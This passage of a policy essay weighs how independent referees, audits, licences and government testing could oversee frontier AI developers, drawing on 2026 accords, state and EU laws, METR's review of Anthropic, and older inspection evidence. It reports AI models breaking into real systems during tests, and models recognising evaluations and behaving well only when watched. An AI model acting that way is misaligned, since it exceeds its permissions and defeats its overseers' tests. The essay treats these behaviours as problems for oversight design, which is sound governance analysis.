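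A power to delay also needs a rule for what happens if the referee does nothing. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. But a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. An overworked AI referee would let dangerous models through under the merger rule and hold safe ones back under the drug rule.

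A referee with power only over releases would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests. A referee that could stop training could address such dangers earlier, but it would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. It would therefore have weaker evidence than when it rules on a release, even though stopping training is more drastic.

### Promises to the White House

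On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
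- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The first layer covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), it also includes ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as several of the signatories' models had done that summer.

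The accord created no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

An auditor under the accord can report to the company's board but has no power to make it act. Desai points out that the signatories also did not define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit missed the main risks.

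The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House published in early December. By December 31, each company is due to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to convene the board committee. So each company can choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor would presumably apply, and it writes those standards itself. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

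These promises still have some value. American regulators can sue companies that deceive consumers, and they might sue a company that announced an audit it never commissioned. But if a company promised to hire an auditor without specifying how good the auditor had to be, it would be hard to prove that the company had broken its promise.

The government has a separate arrangement for testing models itself. Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026. It provides for classified benchmarks for AI models and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the testing framework that followed, under which companies may submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. In early August, officials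 went through the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all called the order an important step.

Government testers can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor would never see. But because participation is voluntary, they can warn officials and the company but can't hold a model back. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While it stays confidential, outsiders can't tell what a model had to do to pass.

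### Laws that require an audit

The states have gone further than Washington. In *Key Institutional Considerations*, Kalkar and colleagues summarise the laws and bills on independent verification organisations (IVOs).

California passed SB 813 in September 2026. It lets an organisation earn official designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing its expertise, independence and methods. Organisations that want to be IVOs must have the designation by 2028. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. But SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and a bad finding has consequences only if a customer, an insurer or a later law imposes them. Under Connecticut's pilot programme, which became law in May, the state instead sets the risk standards and selects up to five IVOs to apply them.

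Under Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, large developers of the most advanced AI must undergo an independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028. A developer can't avoid the audit by declining to cooperate with evaluators. But the audits aren't timed to releases. If faults appear at random through the year, a fault will exist for six months on average before the next audit begins.

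The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would halve that wait by requiring large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce would verify that the developers were mitigating catastrophic risks. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have IVOs assess advanced models for the same kind of risk. Its licences would come mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that already tests models. Both were still proposals when Kalkar and colleagues reviewed them in the autumn.

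The licence in these bills is for the verifier, not for the developer or its model. A law could require every verifier to have a licence and still let a developer release a model that every verifier had failed.

State laws may not last, either. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House's proposed national framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. If Congress passed a version that overrode state audit laws, the Illinois requirement could disappear before the first audit.

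The European Union has a voluntary code backed by a compulsory law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model. They also promise to have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

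Meta declined to sign the code but still has to obey the Act. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those powers exceed anything in the American laws above, though a recall does little good once people have downloaded the model to their own computers.

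### Two stronger proposals from developers

The heads of two leading developers have proposed stronger referees. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most American stockbroking firms have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects their businesses and can fine, suspend or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body with all of these powers could put a developer out of business, but one that copied only FINRA's private status and industry funding would be much weaker.

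Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 includes the strongest power on the scale. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the plan's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development. Amodei would let the government block training that was too risky. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would restrict a company's internal use of a model, which delaying its public release would not.

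Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing research as soon as possible and negotiating with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, a national referee that could stop training would have to choose between letting the danger grow at home and letting a foreign rival catch up, unless there were an international agreement.

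| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Must developers take part? | Strongest response to a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | No | A report to the company's board |
| Testing under the June order | The government, partly in secret | No | A warning from government testers |
| California's SB 813 | IVOs, with methods the state accepts | No | An unfavourable verdict from an IVO |
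| Illinois's SB 315 | The legislature, in outline | Yes, if large | An adverse audit |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Congress, in outline | Yes, if large | A licensed IVO's refusal to verify |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress, in outline | The draft focuses on licensing IVOs | An adverse assessment by a licensed IVO |
| EU AI Act and its code | EU lawmakers, with experts filling in details | Yes for the Act, no for the code | A fine or a recall |
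| Hassabis's proposal | A standards body | Yes, if it copies FINRA | Expulsion, if it copies FINRA |
| Amodei's plan | The government | Yes | A halt to training |

### One bad finding under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans to release an AI agent in three weeks. The developer relies on a monitoring system to alert staff whenever the agent enters a computer it has no permission to use. The developer's own standard requires the monitor to catch at least 95% of such intrusions. An auditor stages 200 intrusions, and the monitor catches 130, or 65%.

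The developer replies that 50 of the 70 missed intrusions used a technique that no agent has tried outside a laboratory. Excluding those 50, the monitor caught 130 out of 150, or 87%. Managers add that they always meant 95% as a target for next year. NASA's officials similarly loosened their rule on cracked turbine blades.

Under a voluntary agreement like the accord, the auditor takes the result to the board committee. A good committee could postpone the release that afternoon, faster than any regulator, but a weak one could accept the lower figure and a promise to improve the monitor after launch. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes its problems, but the company wrote the standard and can decide that 87% isn't a problem. The public may never hear about the test. The company might also have prevented the test by leaving the monitor out of the auditor's contract.

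Suppose the law requires a yearly audit and makes the auditor send the report to a regulator. If the law says that audits must cover the monitor, the company can't leave it out. The company can still release the agent, and if the next audit is eight months away, outsiders may not find the fault before then. But once the report exists, the company takes a legal risk by ignoring it. If the agent later breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers can use the report to show that the company knew its monitor missed a third of intrusions. Releasing the agent despite the report would also be good evidence of recklessness, which could expose the company to punitive damages.

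Finally, suppose the company needs a licence to release the agent, and the pass mark is 190 out of 200. The auditor refuses to grant one. The company must then improve the monitor or appeal, because it didn't set the pass mark and can't change it.

However, a licence needs rules about retakes. A monitor that really catches only 92% of intrusions has about a 7% chance of passing a test of 200 intrusions by luck. If the company took the test five times without improving the monitor, the chance of at least one pass would be about 30%. The referee would have to limit retakes or count all the results together. Strict pass marks can also fail good systems. A monitor that catches exactly 95% would fail the test about 42% of the time, so the referee needs either more trials or some discretion near the pass mark.

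The licence is the only one of the three that reliably keeps the agent from customers. But while the company waits for its certificate, its own staff may keep using the agent with the same faulty monitor. The referee would need to restrict internal use as well to address this.

A referee's powers should depend on where the harm would happen and whether anyone could undo it. Compulsory access and publication would be enough for many faults, because customers and courts can respond to what they know. Where a failure could be severe and irreversible, someone needs the power to stop the release or internal use of a system, because a company is free to ignore a warning. There are three serious objections to granting that power.

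### Rules that keep competitors out

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies ask for expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Amodei had acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of this when it argues for regulation.

The economics behind the charge is sound. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 25% at a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Large companies can also help write the rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a complete blueprint for federal AI law in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. At the time, Washington was still looking for an approach of its own.

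The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act cover only large developers, so a start-up that builds a homework app wouldn't need an audit. This answers much of the objection, but big customers who get used to seeing audit reports may demand them from small firms too. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, warns that a process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market.

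A size limit can also exempt a dangerous model. A small company may build something capable of serious cyberattacks, especially if it can start from a larger company's work. The EU's limit depends on the amount of computing used in training, which is a better guide to how dangerous a model is than company size, but a developer that finds a more efficient method could stay below it. A better rule would require a cheap initial test of every developer's models for dangerous abilities, and a full audit only of developers whose models fail. The government could pay for the initial test so that it would be free for developers of any size.

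Sacks's charge applies at least as well to the White House's own accord. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If Congress later turns those standards into law, companies that weren't at the meetings will have to follow rules their largest competitors wrote. This would be less likely if the standards came from a public body that had to consult small developers.

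A company can also want a good rule for selfish reasons. A brewer whose equipment is already clean may welcome a hygiene law because it will ruin a dirty competitor, and beer drinkers will still be safer. Sacks's accusation is a reason to check, before passing a rule, whom it would exclude and whether it would make anyone safer.

### A veto in the hands of the state

A government with the power to stop any AI model could use it for bad reasons. It might delay a company that had criticised the president, help one that had donated to the president's campaign, or refuse permission until a developer agreed to work for the army. People who fear that AI could give someone too much power have good reason to worry about this too.

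Governments already care about more than safety. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the president's achievements an order preventing the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". A government has some right to choose what it buys, but officials who also controlled a general licence could be tempted to apply the same test to the models everyone else uses.

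Secrecy makes abuse easier. A company that failed a classified test would struggle to show that the test was unfair, and the public couldn't tell a safety decision from a political one. The advocates who wrote to Trump objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to advanced models. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because publishing a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could help someone make them.

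One reply is that a few executives already have the power to decide. Karpf thinks people should stop entrusting so much of it to Amodei. Voters can at least remove a government. But the comparison doesn't entirely favour the state, because a company has competitors and a government usually doesn't. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can use another model, while a company blocked by the national government may have no alternative.

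A better reply is to limit the veto:

- The organisation that tests the model should not be the one that decides whether to block it, so that an official who wants to block a model needs someone else's evidence.
- The law should list the permitted grounds, such as a serious risk of mass death or of losing control of the model, and exclude its political opinions.
- An order should expire after a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, unless the government persuades a court to renew it.
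- The government should publish its reasons, with secret details removed, and a judge should be able to see the full version.

These limits work best for a short delay to a finished model, because the referee can test the model and the company can fix any fault. They work less well for an order to stop training, because the evidence is a forecast and a court may be reluctant to overrule the government on national security. The law should therefore allow such an order only under a condition known in advance, such as a model reaching a specified level of ability without the required safeguards. Otherwise, officials could stop training whenever they felt uneasy, and companies would have to focus on pleasing them instead of making models safe.

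### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but they aren't trained to judge whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is worth taking for better medicines. The people who would bear the risk have as much right to an opinion on that as an evaluator does, and a referee made up of specialists might impose its own preferences on them.

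Kalkar and colleagues accept this objection and propose a division of labour. Lawmakers would decide which AI systems need independent verification, based on factors such as how severe and reversible a harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. IVOs would then check systems against those requirements, but they would not decide which risks warrant regulation. The need for verification can depend on how people use a model. For example, an employer might need verification to screen job applicants with a model but not to draft emails with it.

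Polls suggest that the public would accept a role for experts. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed AI progress. In another survey, by Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, 56% trusted independent experts to develop such rules. But people could trust experts to write rules without wanting them to choose how many deaths are acceptable.

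Facts and values are harder to separate than the proposed division of labour suggests. Suppose a legislature allows a model only if the yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people is below 1 in 10,000. An honest evaluator might put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The legal limit falls inside that range, so whoever chooses which estimate to use decides how much risk the public will run. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point in 1953, arguing that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

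American bills that leave the standard vague would make this problem worse. If the law only requires a developer to mitigate catastrophic risk, the IVO has to decide how much mitigation is enough, which is a political decision that would look like a technical one. A voluntary scheme doesn't avoid the problem, because the company then makes the decision. Even OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Fortune that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with experts informing them.

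Ordinary people can handle such decisions when someone explains the facts, as the residents' review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts showed with recombinant DNA. A legislature could hold public hearings before setting a limit for AI. It could also specify in advance what an agency should do when an evaluator's range spans the limit. The law might require the agency to use the pessimistic end of the range for irreversible harms, and the middle for harms that a company could repair and pay for.

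## Whether a referee would judge better, and what it would cost

A referee that can stop releases is useful only if it stops the right ones. Nobody has compared AI developers that have a referee with similar developers that don't. The closest evidence comes from older industries, where researchers could count injuries and deaths.

### Inspected factories and accredited hospitals

California's workplace safety agency picks some of the firms it inspects at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't, all in industries with many injuries. After an inspection, a firm's injury rate fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of its injuries fell by 26%. Both figures are uncertain, and the true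 fall in injuries could plausibly be between 2% and 18%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

The study's design was a little weaker than the word "randomized" suggests. The Department of Labor's review of it, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, notes that the researchers never saw the list from which the agency drew its names, so they had to build the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate. A later trial removed most of this doubt. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, describes it as a large randomised trial of federal inspections at the most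 hazardous workplaces outside construction, many with injury rates two to four times the national average. The same three researchers reported in 2023 that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9%.

The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, an American hospital can either have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor to review it. In the BMJ in 2018, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues used the records of more than four million patients to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals died within 30 days, a difference the researchers did not consider statistically significant. After common operations,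 the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. A slightly smaller share of medical patients from accredited hospitals were readmitted within a month, but patients rated those hospitals slightly lower.

The Californian comparison firms had received no recent inspection, while every hospital in the BMJ study was either privately accredited or inspected by the state. The two studies therefore don't show that public inspection works and private accreditation doesn't. Accreditation could be saving many lives if state inspection saves about as many. The two groups of hospitals also differed in size and location, and no statistical adjustment removes such differences completely.

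We still have reasons to expect more from a factory inspector than from a hospital accreditor. A missing guard on a saw is easy to see and cheap to replace, whereas a patient's survival depends on hundreds of small decisions that a visitor never sees. The inspector can also fine the firm, while hospitals pay the accreditor that reviews them, which is the kind of conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

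Inspections may also improve behaviour only while the inspectors are present. Accreditors arrive at American hospitals unannounced and stay for several days. Barnett, Olenski and Jena found in 2017 that 7.03% of patients admitted during these visits died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks just before and after. At major teaching hospitals the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. Staff apparently did something better during the visits and stopped afterwards.

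Some dangers in AI resemble the missing guard, such as the internet connection that staff overlooked in Anthropic's test environment. Predicting whether a model will deceive its users after six months of heavy use is more like predicting which patients will survive, and a referee's visit will probably help less with that.

### How far an auditor can vouch for a developer

How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor saw and how much it had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind of audit was done.

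| Level | What the auditor can vouch for | Reliance on the company's word | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | The company's risks more broadly | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Little | No |
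| AAL-4 | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Almost none | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 for those closest to the front. They admit that neither the technology nor the organisations needed for the top two levels exist yet. Until they do, an auditor can catch a careless developer, but a developer that deliberately hides something has a good chance of succeeding. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR later said that its own current practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

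Even AAL-2 requires more access than most evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internals, the training process, the records of important decisions and how the company divides its computing power. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted access to details of their models and given evaluators very little time to produce results. Developers can also refuse evaluation altogether. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

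### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best available test of what an outsider with good access can add. It concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's development of better AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this speedup. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

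In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

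On that indicator, the public statement was correct by 0.03, but an ordinary reader could have taken it to mean 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR told the public about this doubt, which Anthropic's staff had also written down but the company had not disclosed.

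METR also made its own estimate. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks on the project. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, but did not try out the unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind this:

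- On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

An outside referee can still be unsure of the answer to a hard question. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

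METR's independence does not explain the accuracy it did achieve. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasts may not have covered exactly what METR measured. But if METR's final estimate is about right, Anthropic's misleading statement in August was closer to the truth than the guesses of independent experts who hadn't seen the data. A referee without access to that data might have left the public worse informed.

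A referee with access to the data must also be able to interpret it, and METR has shown some skill at that. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same subject and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR does not criticise everything it reviews. In March, it found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly in another report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

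### A verdict that nobody can check

The public can see METR's conclusion about Anthropic but not most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it hid. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow the company down.

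Anthropic had the sole right to decide on redactions. Partway through the project, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this division, which Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should be able to see. METR observed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

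Cotra works at METR, but she was not on the project and did not see the unredacted report. In her article, she concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up were redacted, so even she had to trust her colleagues' judgment on that point.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, also asked Anthropic for the full report, without success. On December 4 White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a good reason not to publish something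 does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

Byrne is right about that. Trade secrets justify a short list of readers, but that list could include a committee or a second evaluator able to repeat METR's analysis. Otherwise the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Trusting METR is an improvement, because it has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but a finding that others can test would be much better.

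The report may still have had an effect. Shortly before METR published it, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, five days after publication, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that METR had persuaded it.

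### Models that recognise a test

Even with complete access and an honest developer, an evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official emissions test and turn up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured emissions properly, but their results did not show how the cars behaved outside the tests.

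Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model can acquire a similar habit without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour in artificial exercises. If those exercises share features, such as oddly convenient temptations or companies with made-up names, a model may learn to behave well when it notices them rather than in general. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that the best model they studied was already good at recognising tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

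An AI agent that recognises tests can greatly distort an evaluation. Suppose an agent would misuse a password in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. An evaluator who sets it 1,000 tasks will see it misbehave in about five of them, and will report a rate of 0.5% instead of 5%. If the agent recognises 99% of tests, there is about a 60% chance that the evaluator will see no misbehaviour at all. Setting ten times as many tasks of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not the bias, because the agent would still recognise the same share of them.

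Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after discounting signs that they were not in a simulation. A model that thinks it is in a game may do things that it would not do to a real hospital. So evaluators can't simply assume that models behave worse in real use than in tests and add a safety margin.

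Researchers caught Volkswagen by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Evaluators can similarly study what AI models do in real work, through monitoring and incident reports. They can also build tests from records of real tasks, which makes the tests harder to distinguish from real use. Both methods need more access than testing through a public website, and with monitoring, the first sign of trouble may be the harm itself. A referee that could inspect internal use before a release would at least see the model working on real tasks while fewer people depended on it.

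### What a certificate leaves out

A referee's approval can do harm if people think it covers more than it does. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with a European safety mark, and the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with cheap silicone not meant for medical use, and by then about 300,000 women had them.

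TÜV had checked what the rules of the time required. But a patient who saw the safety mark would reasonably have thought that someone had examined the implant. Without the mark, more surgeons might have asked what was in the implant.

People can easily misread AI audits in the same way, because a model changes more often than an implant does. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, purpose, users and connected tools that the evaluator examined. If a bank's customer-service assistant passes an audit, we learn little about how the same model would behave with permission to move money. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or people find new uses for it. They want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being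 true.

An expiry date would help with honest customers, but some customers will have reasons to ignore it. An executive who wants to replace a department with AI agents needs something to show the board, and can say "independently audited" without mentioning the audit's limits. A referee could reduce this misuse by refusing to issue an overall pass and by saying at the top of its report what it had not tested. These practices would make the report more accurate but harder to sell, so paid auditors are unlikely to adopt them unless a rule requires every auditor to do so.

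### Why referees tend to hold things up

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve a sedative called thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children in countries that had allowed it. Kelsey's decision was right, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it. Later officials also learned from her example that they could be honored for refusing a drug.

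Patients who die because a drug has not yet been approved seldom know that it would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that he could not find a case in its history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a new drug, but that hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count. An official who wants to keep the job will therefore delay a doubtful drug, even when the expected benefit to patients exceeds the expected harm.

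In 1992 the FDA began to collect fees from drug companies and accepted review deadlines in return. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they counted drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe. Even on extreme assumptions, those drugs had taken no more than about 56,000 years of life. By this estimate the old system had been too slow. But the faster system still rejected bad drugs, so the estimate doesn't show that patients would have been better off with no referee.

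But deadlines can cause problems too. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported, also in 2008, that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding was correct, some reviewers were rushing, and an AI referee with a fixed 30 or 60 days would be tempted to do the same.

The response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster shows what can happen when a frightening accident changes the politics. Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity within months of the accident in 2011. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that power companies replaced the lost electricity mostly by burning more coal and importing power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, none of whom can be identified. The figure depends on disputed estimates of how deadly small amounts of pollution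 are, but it would have to be far too high for the shutdown to have saved lives on balance. In Japan, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that electricity prices rose when the reactors stopped, so people heated their homes less, and more of them died from the cold than from the accident itself.

The German government, not the technical referee, chose the shutdown. The referee, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, had reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. A competent referee can therefore moderate the response to a disaster, if politicians listen to it.

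An AI referee would probably feel the same pull towards caution, but less strongly in some cases. When a model is delayed, its wealthy owner will publicize the cures and jobs that are waiting. The harm from a risky release may be harder to see, for example if fraud rises a little everywhere. The pull would be strongest for harms that make the news, such as a break-in at a hospital, and weakest for slow, scattered ones, so a referee could be too strict with some models and too lax with others.

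### Counting both errors

A referee is worth having if the disasters it prevents would do more harm than the delays it causes. Suppose developers plan 100 releases, five of which would each cause a disaster. The referee catches 80% of the dangerous releases, so it prevents four disasters. It also holds up 10% of the 95 safe ones, or 9.5 on average. Each stopped release loses one unit of benefit, counting the public's loss as well as the company's. This includes the dangerous releases, because someone has to fix them before anyone can use them. The total loss is 13.5 units for four prevented disasters, so the referee is worth having if preventing a disaster is worth more than 13.5 ÷ 4, or about 3.4 units.

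That assumes the developers would have released all five dangerous models. If their own checks would have stopped half of them, only 2.5 reach the referee, which catches two and still delays 9.5 safe releases. The cost is then 11.5 units for two prevented disasters, and the break-even value rises to 5.75. The table shows the break-even value under other assumptions, each for 100 planned releases.

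| Assumption | Disasters the referee prevents | Releases it holds up | Break-even value of preventing a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers stop no dangerous releases | 4 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Developers stop half | 2 | 11.5 | 5.75 |
| Developers stop nine in ten | 0.4 | 9.9 | 25 |
| Developers stop half, and the referee picks 10% of releases at random | 0.25 | 9.75 | 39 |
| Developers stop half, and every release has to wait for the referee | 2 | 97.5 | 49 |
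| Developers stop half, but only 1 release in 1,000 is dangerous | 0.04 | 10.03 | 251 |

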